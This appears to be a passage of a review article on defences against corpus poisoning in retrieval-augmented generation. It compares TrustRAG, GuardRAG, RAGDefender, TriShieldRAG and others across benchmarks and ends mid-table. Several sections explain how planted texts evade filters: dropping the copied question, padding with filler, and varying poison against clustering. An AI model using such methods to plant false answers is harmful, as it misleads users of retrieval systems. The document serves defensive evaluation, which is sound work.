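Very short answers also cause false matches. If the attacker's answer is "no" and a program looks for those two letters anywhere in the output, even "I don't know" counts as a successful attack, because "know" contains "no". The error varies by model, since some models write more than others. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) scored four generators by phrase matching and with GPT-4 as a judge. Attack success rates were 8 to 13 points lower with the judge, and a different generator looked the most resistant.

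### Who ran the comparison

In each of the three papers, the team ran both its own defence and the defences it was compared with, and its own came out best overall. No team tested either of the other two teams' defences, so there is no direct comparison of TrustRAG, GuardRAG and RAGDefender on the same generator.

Some of the comparisons are also unequal. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender lowered Gemini's ASR from 89% to 2%, against 69% for RobustRAG and 24% for Discern-and-Answer. But they ran Discern-and-Answer only with its own fine-tuned generator, FiD, so the 24% comes from a different and much older model. Planted passages also outnumbered harmless ones four to one in that test, and RobustRAG's vote can't be expected to work when most passages are planted.

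RAGDefender did worse on HotpotQA in Dekel and colleagues' tests with one planted document than in Kim and colleagues' original tests. The two groups used different generators, but their tests also differed in other ways, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to the generator.

Even without a defence, results differ from one paper to another. On HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues measured an ASR of 48% for GPT-4o with one planted text per question, while Jiao and colleagues measured 30% with five. More planted texts should make an attack stronger, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the number of documents, the prompts, the questions or the version of GPT-4o. The safest comparisons are therefore between models or defences within one paper.

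### The newest generators tested

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, are the newest generators in the three papers. With GuardRAG, their average ASRs were 4.7% and 3.8%, no better than GPT-4o's 3.4%, though the scoring may have overstated GPT-5's ASR. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the six models in seven of the nine tests. There are no undefended results for either newer model, so these figures show that GuardRAG can be used with newer generators and that their ASR is low when it is, but not whether they needed the defence.

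There is little evidence on models that reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 can do so, but Jiao and colleagues don't state which reasoning setting they used. Choudhary and colleagues tested their attention filter with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and one setting of the filter made the *PoisonedRAG* attack slightly more successful. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a contradiction between documents, but also more chances to repeat a planted claim, which phrase matching would count as a successful attack if the reasoning is part of the output.

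## Do the gains hold on other datasets, with other retrievers and with differently written poison?

An operator who uses the same generator as the published tests may still have a different corpus and retriever, and may face an attacker who writes poison differently. Most of the tests use NQ, HotpotQA or MS MARCO, and much of the poison comes from *PoisonedRAG* or follows its method. A filter that does well on these tests may detect poisoning in general or only a pattern specific to that attack.

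### More correct documents, weaker attacks

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. It includes the three usual question-answering datasets, a fourth called SQuAD, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. They also made a medium and a large expansion of each dataset by adding texts that contain the correct answer and are close in meaning to the target questions. The table shows the ASR of some of the attacks with no defence, on the original datasets and the medium expansions.

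| Attack | NQ | NQ, expanded | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, white-box | 64% | 15% | 79% | 20% |
| Injected instruction, white-box | 97% | 14% | 100% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, main version | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as knowledge | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |
| Blocker with an instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 100% | 0% |

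The added texts push many planted texts out of the prompt. The benchmark measures this with an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. For the main version of CorruptRAG on NQ, the F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.07, so the generator rarely received a planted text. For black-box PoisonedRAG, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.48. Roughly half of its planted texts probably still reached the prompt, yet the attack succeeded on only 11% of the questions, so correct texts seem to help even alongside planted ones. Retrieving more texts from the expanded datasets brought in more poison but didn't raise the ASR.

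Zhang and colleagues write that attacks optimised for a single text remain highly successful on the expanded datasets, and give the main version of CorruptRAG as their example. In the results above, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fits that description much better than the main version does.

None of the three categories of defence gave full protection:

- Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked against attacks that block answers but gave limited protection against false answers.
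- Defences that try to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks.
- Hybrid defences, which combine detection with changes to the prompt or system, did best but stopped only some of the attacks.

The prompt-based defences may have done better against blockers because these often contain an instruction, which a prompt can tell the model to ignore.

The benchmark also shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the dataset. AgentPoison, a trigger-based attack, filled every place in the prompt on all five original datasets, yet it succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of them and never on BoolQ. Poison written for ordinary RAG also worked against several more advanced RAG designs, but it did much worse against systems that decide for each question whether to retrieve anything.

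A defence can help more on a corpus where the answer appears only once, as a company's notice policy might, than on one with many correct texts on each subject. Most attacks on the second kind of corpus fail even without a defence.

### When correct documents look like poison

Adding correct texts weakens attacks, but it can also cause errors in filters that look for groups of similar documents. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean documents in three versions: as retrieved, with near-identical copies of correct passages added, and with paraphrases of those passages added.

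| Clean documents | Accuracy | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 90% | 11% |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27% |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 36% |

GuardRAG's near-duplicate removal handled the copies but not the paraphrases. It treated groups of paraphrases as attacks and removed an average of 3.6 of the ten documents per question, and accuracy fell by 18 points. A corpus with many independent accounts of the same fact, like those in the expanded benchmark, could have a similar effect.

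GuardRAG's protection also varied between the three usual datasets. Averaged over the six generators, the ASR of black-box *PoisonedRAG* was 0.8% on NQ, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS MARCO. For the white-box version, it was about 6% on both NQ and HotpotQA, and 16% on MS MARCO, where the planted texts for 18% of the questions fell into more than one group. For PoisonCraft, however, the average ASR was highest on NQ, and all three averages were between 2% and 5%.

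### A question copied into every planted text

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym examined whether filters recognise poison by features that come from how researchers construct it. They measured two such features. Containment is the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of planted texts whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus. Neither measure requires running a defence.

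They used four corpora, with these values for *PoisonedRAG* texts:

| Corpus | Source | Documents | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | NQ | 24,295 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | PubMedQA | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial | FinQA and TAT-QA | 24,991 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | CUAD contracts | 33,530 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every planted text contains the question, and those in the medical corpus are all unusually short as well, typically about 42 words. The legal corpus is a special case because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so almost any other length stands out.

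The *PoisonedRAG* code adds the question to a passage when inserting it into the corpus, but the files that Zou and colleagues released contain only the passages. Two teams can therefore both report tests against *PoisonedRAG* but use different texts, depending on whether they ran the code or took the passages from the files.

On NQ, Kumar and Sahaym ran each filter on the released passages with the question in front, then again with only the question removed. Without the question in front, the retriever still returned 93% of the planted texts among its top ten, down from 99%.

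| Filter | Miss rate, with question | Miss rate, without | AUROC, with question | AUROC, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter of Cheng and colleagues | 19.1% | 76.3% | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.773 | 0.729 |
| DRS | 85.4% | 93.0% | 0.539 | 0.450 |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | – | – |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | – | – |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | – | – |
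| Trained scorer of Kumar and Sahaym | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The filter of Cheng and colleagues is the RAGuard from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. It compares how predictable the two halves of a document are to GPT-2, and measures how similar the document is to the question. If any of three tests gives a value in the outermost 2.5% of the range for clean documents, it removes the document. A copied question raises the similarity and may also make the two halves differ more. Without the question, the filter missed three quarters of the planted texts instead of a fifth. (DRS, another filter in the table, looks for unusual shifts in a document's embedding and did poorly either way.)

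Kumar and Sahaym also built a detector that only checks whether a document contains the question. On NQ, it missed none of the planted texts that contained the question and 88% of those that didn't. If a sophisticated filter does no better than this detector on the usual poison, that result doesn't show that the filter uses any other evidence.

TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender lost much less, because they look for similar documents, and five passages that make the same false claim remain similar even without the question in them. To check this, Kumar and Sahaym also ran the two teams' released code. For each question, they combined five clean passages with the five planted ones, then ran each filter on all ten and again on only the five closest to the question.

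| Filter and input | Poison removed, with question | Poison removed, without | Poison left per question, with | Poison left per question, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten | 99.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% | 83.0% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% | 1.37 | 0.97 |

When the filters received all ten passages, deleting the question from the planted texts made little difference. It mattered more with the top five, because it changed which passages the filters received. On average, 4.8 of the top five were planted texts when the question was included and 2.4 when it was deleted. A smaller set of planted texts is harder for a clustering filter to find. RAGDefender removed a lower share of the planted texts without the question, but fewer reached the generator because the retriever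 had returned fewer.

TrustRAG's 99% in the top-five test also looks better than it is. With the question in place, all five passages were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG passed no documents to the generator for 84 of them. The filter removed the poison, but there was almost nothing else to keep, so the test is weak evidence that it can distinguish poisoned documents from harmless ones.

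### TrustRAG's own test without the question

Zhou and colleagues had already tested the complete TrustRAG system on planted texts that included the question and on planted texts that did not. They also had a language model write more diverse poison, using prompts that varied its meaning, logic and style. They used Mistral Nemo as the generator and NQ as the dataset. The table gives accuracy, then ASR.

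| Planted texts | With question | Without question | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% / 14% | 67% / 11% | 68% / 1% |
| 2 | 65% / 4% | 65% / 1% | 67% / 5% |
| 3 | 66% / 3% | 63% / 2% | 65% / 5% |
| 4 | 65% / 1% | 64% / 2% | 64% / 9% |

On these figures, TrustRAG doesn't depend on the copied question. Diverse poison may be somewhat harder to handle in larger amounts, since the ASR with four planted texts was 9%, compared with 1% and 2% for the other kinds. With one planted text, the ASR was lowest for diverse poison, but a clustering filter can't use similarity between planted texts when there is only one.

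The test can't show how many planted texts the filter removed, because it measures the whole system and Mistral can answer 70% of NQ questions from memory. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many of these texts the retriever returned in each condition. If deleting the question kept some planted texts out of the prompt, part of the low ASR comes from a weaker attack.

According to Kumar and Sahaym, the TrustRAG paper describes poison without the question as its default, but the released attack code always adds the question. The published numbers are consistent with the paper's description. In the main results for Mistral on NQ with one planted text, accuracy was 67% and ASR was 11%, the same as in the test without the question. If the main experiments did omit the question, anyone who runs the released code is testing TrustRAG against different poison from the poison used in the paper.

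### Poison of a normal length

On the medical corpus, four of the eight scoring systems that Kumar and Sahaym tested caught every planted text. To find out how much this depended on the texts being short, they added filler until the texts were as long as ordinary medical documents. They used three kinds of filler: sentences from clean documents, such sentences with their words shuffled, and made-up words. The table shows the miss rates.

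| Filter | No filler | Clean sentences | Shuffled words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| Filter of Cheng and colleagues | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained scorer of Kumar and Sahaym | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

The perplexity filter's success depends on the content of the filler, not the length of the text. It fails on texts padded with clean sentences but catches every text padded to the same length with shuffled words, because fluent filler lowers a document's perplexity and jumbled filler raises it. Testing only clean sentences would have suggested that length caused the failure. An earlier draft of the paper used this failure as its main example, which Kumar and Sahaym withdrew after the test with shuffled words.

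TrustRAG's first stage failed with all three fillers, which the study interprets as dependence on length. A more specific explanation is that the filler makes the planted texts less alike. Suppose two planted texts of 40 words share 30 words in the same order. Their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 30 / 80, or 0.75, which is above TrustRAG's threshold of 0.25. If different filler is added to bring each text to 240 words, with no further matches, the score falls to 60 / 480, or 0.125, and TrustRAG no longer removes the texts even though they still make the same false claim.

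The results on the legal corpus fit this explanation. Planted texts there typically had 85 words, so they needed much less filler to reach 150. TrustRAG's miss rate rose only from 0.4% to about 4% when the filler was clean sentences or shuffled words, and to 14% when it was made-up words.

RAGDefender may have worked better against shuffled and made-up words because it has no fixed similarity threshold, so planted texts can become less alike and still be the most similar in the set. GuardRAG's separate threshold for each question might help in the same way, but Kumar and Sahaym didn't test it.

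### How a ranking can survive when the decision fails

Many filters give each document a score and remove those above a threshold. AUROC measures only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ · P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ is the score of a poisoned document and s₋ that of a harmless one. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula.

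Suppose poisoned documents score about 0.99, harmless ones score about 0.01, and the filter removes anything above 0.5. An attacker then writes longer texts, and the scores of poisoned documents fall to 0.30 while those of harmless ones rise to 0.05. Every poisoned document still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC remains a perfect 1. But no poisoned document now scores above 0.5, so the filter removes none of them.

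Kumar and Sahaym's trained scorer had an AUROC of 0.953 on medical poison padded with shuffled words, yet it missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its usual threshold. It would have missed 32.1% at a threshold that wrongly removes 5% of harmless documents. The scorer had learned in training that short documents tend to be poisoned, so it treated longer ones as safer. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length as an input, the miss rate fell to 2.6%.

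An operator can partly repair such a failure by moving the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym tried a rule that sets it from the scores of clean documents, without needing examples of attacks. The rule lowered the miss rate on medical poison padded with clean sentences from 98.3% to 75.0%.

No threshold helps if the scorer can't rank poisoned texts apart from genuine ones. Deleting the copied question from the medical poison and also padding it reduced the scorer's AUROC to 0.503, which is chance. But these changes also weakened the attack, because the retriever then returned only 18% of the planted texts. Taking a genuine passage, changing only the target fact and adjusting the length worked better for the attacker. On NQ, the retriever still returned 86% of these texts, and the scorer missed 95% of them.

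The title *Ranking Is Not Deciding* fits some of these failures better than others. For the filter of Cheng and colleagues, deleting the question damaged both the ranking and the decision. Even at a threshold that wrongly removes 5% of harmless documents, its miss rate rose from 22% to 80%. TrustRAG's first stage doesn't score individual documents, so it has no AUROC to show whether its ranking survived. The trained scorer is the clearest case of a surviving ranking, but even that depends on the type of model. A set of decision trees trained on the same features missed none of the padded medical texts.

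A training-free filter with a fixed threshold can still fail in this way. If its designers report only AUROC, an operator can't tell whether the filter would catch anything at the threshold supplied with it.

### What 21 evaluations used as poison

Kumar and Sahaym also checked the papers and any released code or data for 21 published evaluations of defences to find out how the planted texts were made.

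| Poison | Evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues |
| Repeats a passage or has an unusual length | 5 | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, RADAR, AV Filter, D-SCAN |
| Has neither cue | 2 | GMTP, the leave-one-out RAGuard |
| Unclear from what the researchers published | 6 | *RevPRAG*, the filter of Cheng and colleagues |

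For question answering, the planted texts repeat the same false passage ten times in the ReliabilityRAG tests, five times in the RADAR tests and twice in the AV Filter tests.

The survey doesn't show which of the available cues a defence used. TrustRAG's first stage did well on NQ when the poison didn't contain a copy of the question, although the poison in its released tests does. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, most detectors did badly even though the poison contained the question. Repetition probably matters little to RobustRAG, which gives each document one vote however often the document repeats a claim. It could matter more to the AV Filter, since a repeated passage may attract more of the generator's attention.

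GuardRAG isn't in the survey. Jiao and colleagues say they used the released *PoisonedRAG* passages unchanged, and none of the ten planted texts printed in their two examples starts with the question. Their black-box tests may therefore have used passages that don't start with it. If so, GuardRAG's low miss rates in those tests don't depend on this cue, though they still depend on having several similar texts.

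According to the survey, 12 of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate at the threshold they use, and only one gives a ranking measure such as AUROC. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it appears to include TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues report the share of harmless documents that TrustRAG's filter keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share it removes.

### How much weight the audit can bear

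The paper is a small-scale preprint. The main tests used 40 questions per corpus, and the test of the released code used 100. The largest corpus in the main tests has about 34,000 documents, whereas the full NQ corpus has 2.7 million. In a larger corpus, planted texts would compete with more genuine ones, so fewer of those that don't copy the question would reach the prompt. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever for most tests. They also mainly measured what the filters removed, so a high miss rate doesn't show how often a current generator would give the false answer.

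The count of ten defences is also generous, because three are the same trained scorer with different thresholds. The other seven are published methods that Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented, and they ran the original code for only two. Their TrustRAG used a similarity threshold of 0.88 instead of the paper's 0.85, though Zhou and colleagues found that small changes in this setting matter little. Their ReliabilityRAG missed 94% of the planted texts on NQ, but the result is weak evidence about the original method, because their version seems to compare the documents directly, whereas the original compares the generator's answers to them.

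The tests on NQ used the *PoisonedRAG* passages written by Zou and colleagues. The tests on the other corpora used poison generated from templates, which can make it easier to detect. The perplexity filter missed 6% of the template texts on the medical corpus and all of the *PoisonedRAG* texts on NQ. The deletion test on NQ is therefore stronger evidence than the padding test on medical texts.

The two cues are only a rough guide to how the miss rate will change. Kumar and Sahaym compared 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, and in 40 the miss rate moved in the opposite direction to the cues' prediction. They claim only that the cues help identify corpora on which defences will look nearly perfect, and they base this claim on four corpora.

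Kumar is also the first author of the leave-one-out RAGuard, so he isn't neutral. The audit doesn't rank that defence, which doesn't fit the format of its tests, against the others. The trained scorer comes from an earlier version of the paper, which a conference rejected. A check of the code found serious errors, including a comparison method that used the test data's correct labels. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all the earlier results, published the reviews and now make no claim for the scorer as a defence. Their openness counts in their favour, but the history is a reason to wait for another team to repeat the work.

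### Other encoders and retrievers

A clustering filter can use a different encoder from the retriever. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG's first stage on NQ with three encoders. The table shows the F1 score for detecting poisoned documents.

| Planted texts | SimCSE | BERT | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| 4 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 90.8 |

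The filter works with all three, but only when there are at least two planted texts. BERT is the weakest, perhaps because the other two were designed to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

The check on shared wording makes the choice of encoder less important. With three planted texts and no such check, the scores were 72.0 for SimCSE, 63.4 for BERT and 86.7 for BGE, a range of 23 points. With the check, the range was less than ten points.

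Changing the retriever can affect a filter even if the filter's encoder stays the same, because the retriever determines how many planted texts reach the filter and which genuine ones come with them. Jiao and colleagues say they evaluated GuardRAG with multiple retrievers, and their experimental set-up lists Contriever (the default), a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, and ANCE. They give no separate results for the last two, so an operator can't tell how well GuardRAG works with either.

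In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, all the retrievers were vulnerable, and more so when they compared embeddings by dot product instead of cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a document vector d, the dot product is

q · d = ‖q‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle. With the dot product, an attacker can also raise a document's score by making its vector longer, which gives an optimised text another way to reach the prompt. A defence tested with one of these measures may receive more poison when the system uses the other.

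### Errors that nobody planted

False documents don't always come from an attacker. RedditQA, a dataset by Huang and colleagues, contains Reddit posts with factual errors and questions that those errors could lead a model to answer wrongly. Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary RAG answered 27.3% of these questions correctly and gave misled answers to 43.8%. With TrustRAG and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose to 72.2% and the share of misled answers fell to 11.9%.

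This is encouraging, since the posts didn't come from a template and nobody had copied the question into them to make them retrievable. Posts by people who made a mistake independently are also less likely to share wording than five versions of one false claim written by a language model. The clustering filter may therefore have found little, and the second stage, which uses the generator's knowledge, probably produced most of the gain.

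But Zhou and colleagues don't report how many RedditQA questions Llama can answer without any documents. If it can answer most of them, a system could reach a similar accuracy by ignoring the posts. TrustRAG gained 45 points over ordinary RAG on RedditQA but only seven on RAMDocs, where models can answer few questions from memory. Zhou and colleagues also tested no other defence on RedditQA, so the result doesn't show whether TrustRAG handles natural errors better than a simpler method that also uses the model's memory.

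## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Researchers usually test a defence with planted texts designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can read the paper first and write texts to evade it. Such adaptive attacks have a long record of success in research on inputs altered to fool classifiers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by attacking the statistic each one measured. Another team later did much the same to thirteen more defences.

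### One rule, many systems

A training-free filter is easy for an attacker to study because it has no private weights. GuardRAG's paper, for example, gives the algorithm, the public encoder and the thresholds, so an attacker can check whether a text would pass before planting it. Keeping the thresholds secret helps only a little, because the attacker still knows that GuardRAG looks for planted texts that lie close together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that publishing a defence may help attackers design new attacks.

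GuardRAG does not use the generator to filter texts, so it can be used with different models, but an attack on it can also be reused across them. A text that gets past the filter when the generator is GPT-5 will also get past it when the generator is Llama 2, as long as the retriever returns the same documents. Many systems search Wikipedia or the web, so one successful text could reach the prompts of several of them.

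A private corpus gives some protection because GuardRAG's threshold depends on the other retrieved documents, which the attacker may not know. Also, a text that gets past the filter won't mislead every generator.

### Planted texts that don't look alike

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG's main assumption with two attacks. In the first, they split the five planted texts for each question into two groups with different content. In the second, the attacker used feedback from the filter to choose texts that were less alike but still easy to retrieve. The table compares both with the ordinary attack on HotpotQA, with Llama 2 13B as the generator.

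| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Planted texts removed | ACC, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 6% | 100% | 88% |
| Two groups | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Optimised against the filter | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

GuardRAG removed 99% of the texts in the two-group test, but its clustering almost certainly put all five together for nearly every question. It removes only one group per question, so it could have removed at most 60% of the texts if they had formed a group of three and a group of two. The test shows that this amount of variation wasn't enough to split the texts, but it doesn't show how GuardRAG would cope with two separate groups.

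The second attack did break the assumption. About 1.4 of every five planted texts got through, and accuracy fell by 24 points. GuardRAG still prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, the attacker searched only a small pool of texts, so a wider search could push the success rate above 23%. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 16% to 32%.

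When Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with more varied planted texts, the ASR on NQ was between 1% and 9% with Mistral Nemo 12B. An appendix to their paper reports how many of these texts reached the filter and how many got through. The table gives the results for five planted texts per question, none with the question copied in front.

| Dataset | Planted texts | Planted share of documents before filter | Planted share after filter | ASR, complete TrustRAG |
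|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Original | 48% | 10% | 1% |
| NQ | Varied | 29% | 22% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 99% | 1% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | Varied | 88% | 50% | 18% |
| MS MARCO | Original | 36% | 7% | 4% |
| MS MARCO | Varied | 20% | 17% | 7% |

The low ASR of 1% on NQ is partly due to poor retrieval. When Zhou and colleagues planted one varied text per question, it reached the top five for only about 23% of the questions. HotpotQA is a better test because the retriever returned most of the varied texts. Many of them passed the clustering filter, and the ASR was more than four times as high as with the original texts.

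Most of the remaining protection came from TrustRAG's second stage, which uses the generator's memory. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 22% with the second stage alone and 18% with both stages.

This attack, which Zhou and colleagues present as adaptive, is only weakly so. The varied texts target the first stage's assumption that planted texts resemble one another, but nobody optimised them against the filter or tried to overcome the second stage. Mohanty and colleagues use a stricter standard from Carlini and colleagues, which requires the attacker to know the defence and optimise against it. GuardRAG's second test meets that standard better than TrustRAG's does.

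Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, because varied texts get past the filter but only similar ones mislead the generator. They don't report the attack success rate for varied texts without a defence, so their results can't confirm this. GuardRAG's second test is evidence against a strong trade-off, since the less similar texts still succeeded 77% of the time without a defence. However, Llama 2 13B is easy to mislead, and a stronger generator might be misled less often.

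### Three layers and one blind spot

If one filter can fail, an operator may want to add others. TriShieldRAG combines three layers, none of which requires training:

1. A screen checks each document as it enters the corpus. It looks for repetitive wording, a copied question and stock phrases such as "verified records", and blocks documents with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more.
2. A scorer rates the retrieved documents for trust and drops those below 0.35.
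3. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the remaining documents. If they disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents and asks once more.

The trust score in the second layer is

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

Provenance is a rating of the source, consistency is the share of the document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the retriever's score.

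Mohanty and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions per dataset, with five *PoisonedRAG* texts per question. Their adaptive attacker used the same false passages but left out the copied question. The table shows the ASR.

| Dataset | Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | None | 79% | 56% |
| NQ | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

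The first layer had provided nearly all the protection against the ordinary attack. Each planted text scored exactly 0.5, just enough for the screen to block it, and the whole score came from the copied question. Without the copied question, all 500 planted texts passed the screen on each of the three usual corpora. This is direct evidence that one change can work against a shared defence wherever an operator installs it. Mohanty and colleagues say that the change has no downside for the attacker, but on NQ it lowered the undefended ASR by 23 points, probably because the retriever returned fewer planted texts.

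The other two layers then gave no measurable protection. Mohanty and colleagues found that planted texts began to look more consistent than genuine ones once they made up 21% of the retrieved documents on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. They had expected the trust score to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of the documents. Texts that make the same false claim share many words, so a few can dominate the comparison.

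For example, a planted text with a provenance of 0.1, a consistency of 1 and a relevance of 0.8 has a trust score of about 0.56, while a genuine document with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 scores about 0.49. The provenance of 0.1 favours the defence, because the test system labelled the planted documents as poisoned, and a real operator wouldn't have such labels.

The third layer has a similar problem. To measure it, Mohanty and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among five NQ documents and recorded how much the three models agreed, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

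| Planted texts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| Agreement | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The models' answers agreed most when nearly all of them were wrong. Different companies trained the models, but they were all given the same documents and repeated the same false claim. This is the blind spot that the paper's title refers to. The second and third layers both evaluate the retrieved set as a whole, so an attacker who dominates that set defeats both.

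The NQ result suggests that TriShieldRAG makes attacks more successful, but this is less certain. Mohanty and colleagues blame the third layer's retry, which can drop a genuine document when planted ones have higher trust scores. But in the test with fixed numbers of planted texts, the retry dropped a genuine document on only one question in 100 with two planted texts, and on none with three or more. The vote may be the cause, since the two smaller models sometimes outvoted Claude when it was right, while the undefended system used a single model. The six-point gap might also disappear with a different set of 100 questions, and there was no such gap on HotpotQA.

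### When another layer helps

The share of planted texts that get past two layers is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two layers each miss 10% of the texts, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% do when they miss the same texts. An adaptive attacker looks for texts that both layers miss, so each layer's miss rate under an ordinary attack is a poor predictor of their combined miss rate against that attacker.

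TrustRAG's two stages complement each other better than TriShieldRAG's last two layers do. An attacker who varies the planted texts weakens TrustRAG's clustering filter but doesn't change what the generator learned in training, which the second stage relies on. That advantage disappears when the training covered nothing relevant, as with questions about a company's private files.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that having a model answer from each document separately, as RobustRAG does, provides more independence than using models from several companies. Adding a second defence can also do harm. In Dekel and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA with one planted document, adding RAGDefender to SDAG raised the attack success rate from 41% to 50%.

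### Guarantees against any attacker

An attack success rate (ASR) from an experiment reflects only the attacks that someone tried, and a better attack can raise it. RobustRAG's certificate, by contrast, guarantees that no adaptive attack within its limit can make the system fail on the questions it covers, but it covered at most 37% of the questions from NQ.

The certificate covers only a limited number of planted documents, so an attacker can get around it by planting more. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, the attack success rate against RobustRAG was 27% with one planted text, 63% with three and 83% with five. These were ordinary *PoisonedRAG* texts, not adapted to the defence.

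ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is more vulnerable to an adaptive attack, even with few planted documents, because an attacker can try to word a text so that the contradiction check fails.

### Tests by other teams

A team that tests its own defence has little reason to search hard for an attack that breaks it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the opposite incentive. *InceptionRAG* tests several existing defences against a new attack, which breaks the assumption that a planted document looks suspicious when examined alone. The retriever returned ten documents, the attacker planted two, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the generator. Each table cell gives the ASR of *PoisonedRAG*, then that of the new attack.

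| Defence | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 88% | 76% / 90% | 51% / 83% |
| AV Filter | 17% / 72% | 49% / 75% | 37% / 60% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20% / 57% | 65% / 79% | 50% / 76% |
| RAGDefender | 1% / 29% | 13% / 24% | 7% / 42% |

RAGDefender did best, preventing between half and three quarters of the new attack's successes. The AV Filter and ReliabilityRAG prevented far fewer. However, two planted documents are a harder test for the AV Filter than the single one in its designers' main experiments. The new attack worked better on stronger models. Without a defence, its ASR on NQ was 88% for Gemini and 46% for Llama 2 7B. An operator who switches to a more capable generator may therefore become more exposed to it.

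None of the studies that introduce or compare these defences includes an independent test of GuardRAG, TriShieldRAG or the complete TrustRAG against an attack optimised to defeat it, though one may exist elsewhere. Kumar and Sahaym's padding test came closest for TrustRAG, but they didn't optimise the texts against it, and an attacker who did might do better.

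## What do these defences cost in time and in correct answers?

A defence runs on every question, which adds waiting time and model fees. Some defences also lead to fewer correct answers. Only attacked questions benefit, so if attacks are rare, an operator mostly accepts these drawbacks on questions that needed no protection.

### Calls and waiting time

Calls to the generator are usually the slowest part of a RAG system, so the number of calls is a rough guide to how much time a defence adds. The table combines three sets of measurements. Zhou and colleagues timed 100 questions per dataset with Llama 3.1 8B. They give no unit, so the table shows each time as a multiple of plain RAG's. Jiao and colleagues measured seconds per question on two RTX 4090 graphics cards. Kumar and Sahaym timed only the filtering, without the generator, on a desktop processor.

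| Defence | Calls per question | Time, plain RAG = 1 | Time on graphics cards | Filtering only, on a processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 1 | – | – | 19 ms |
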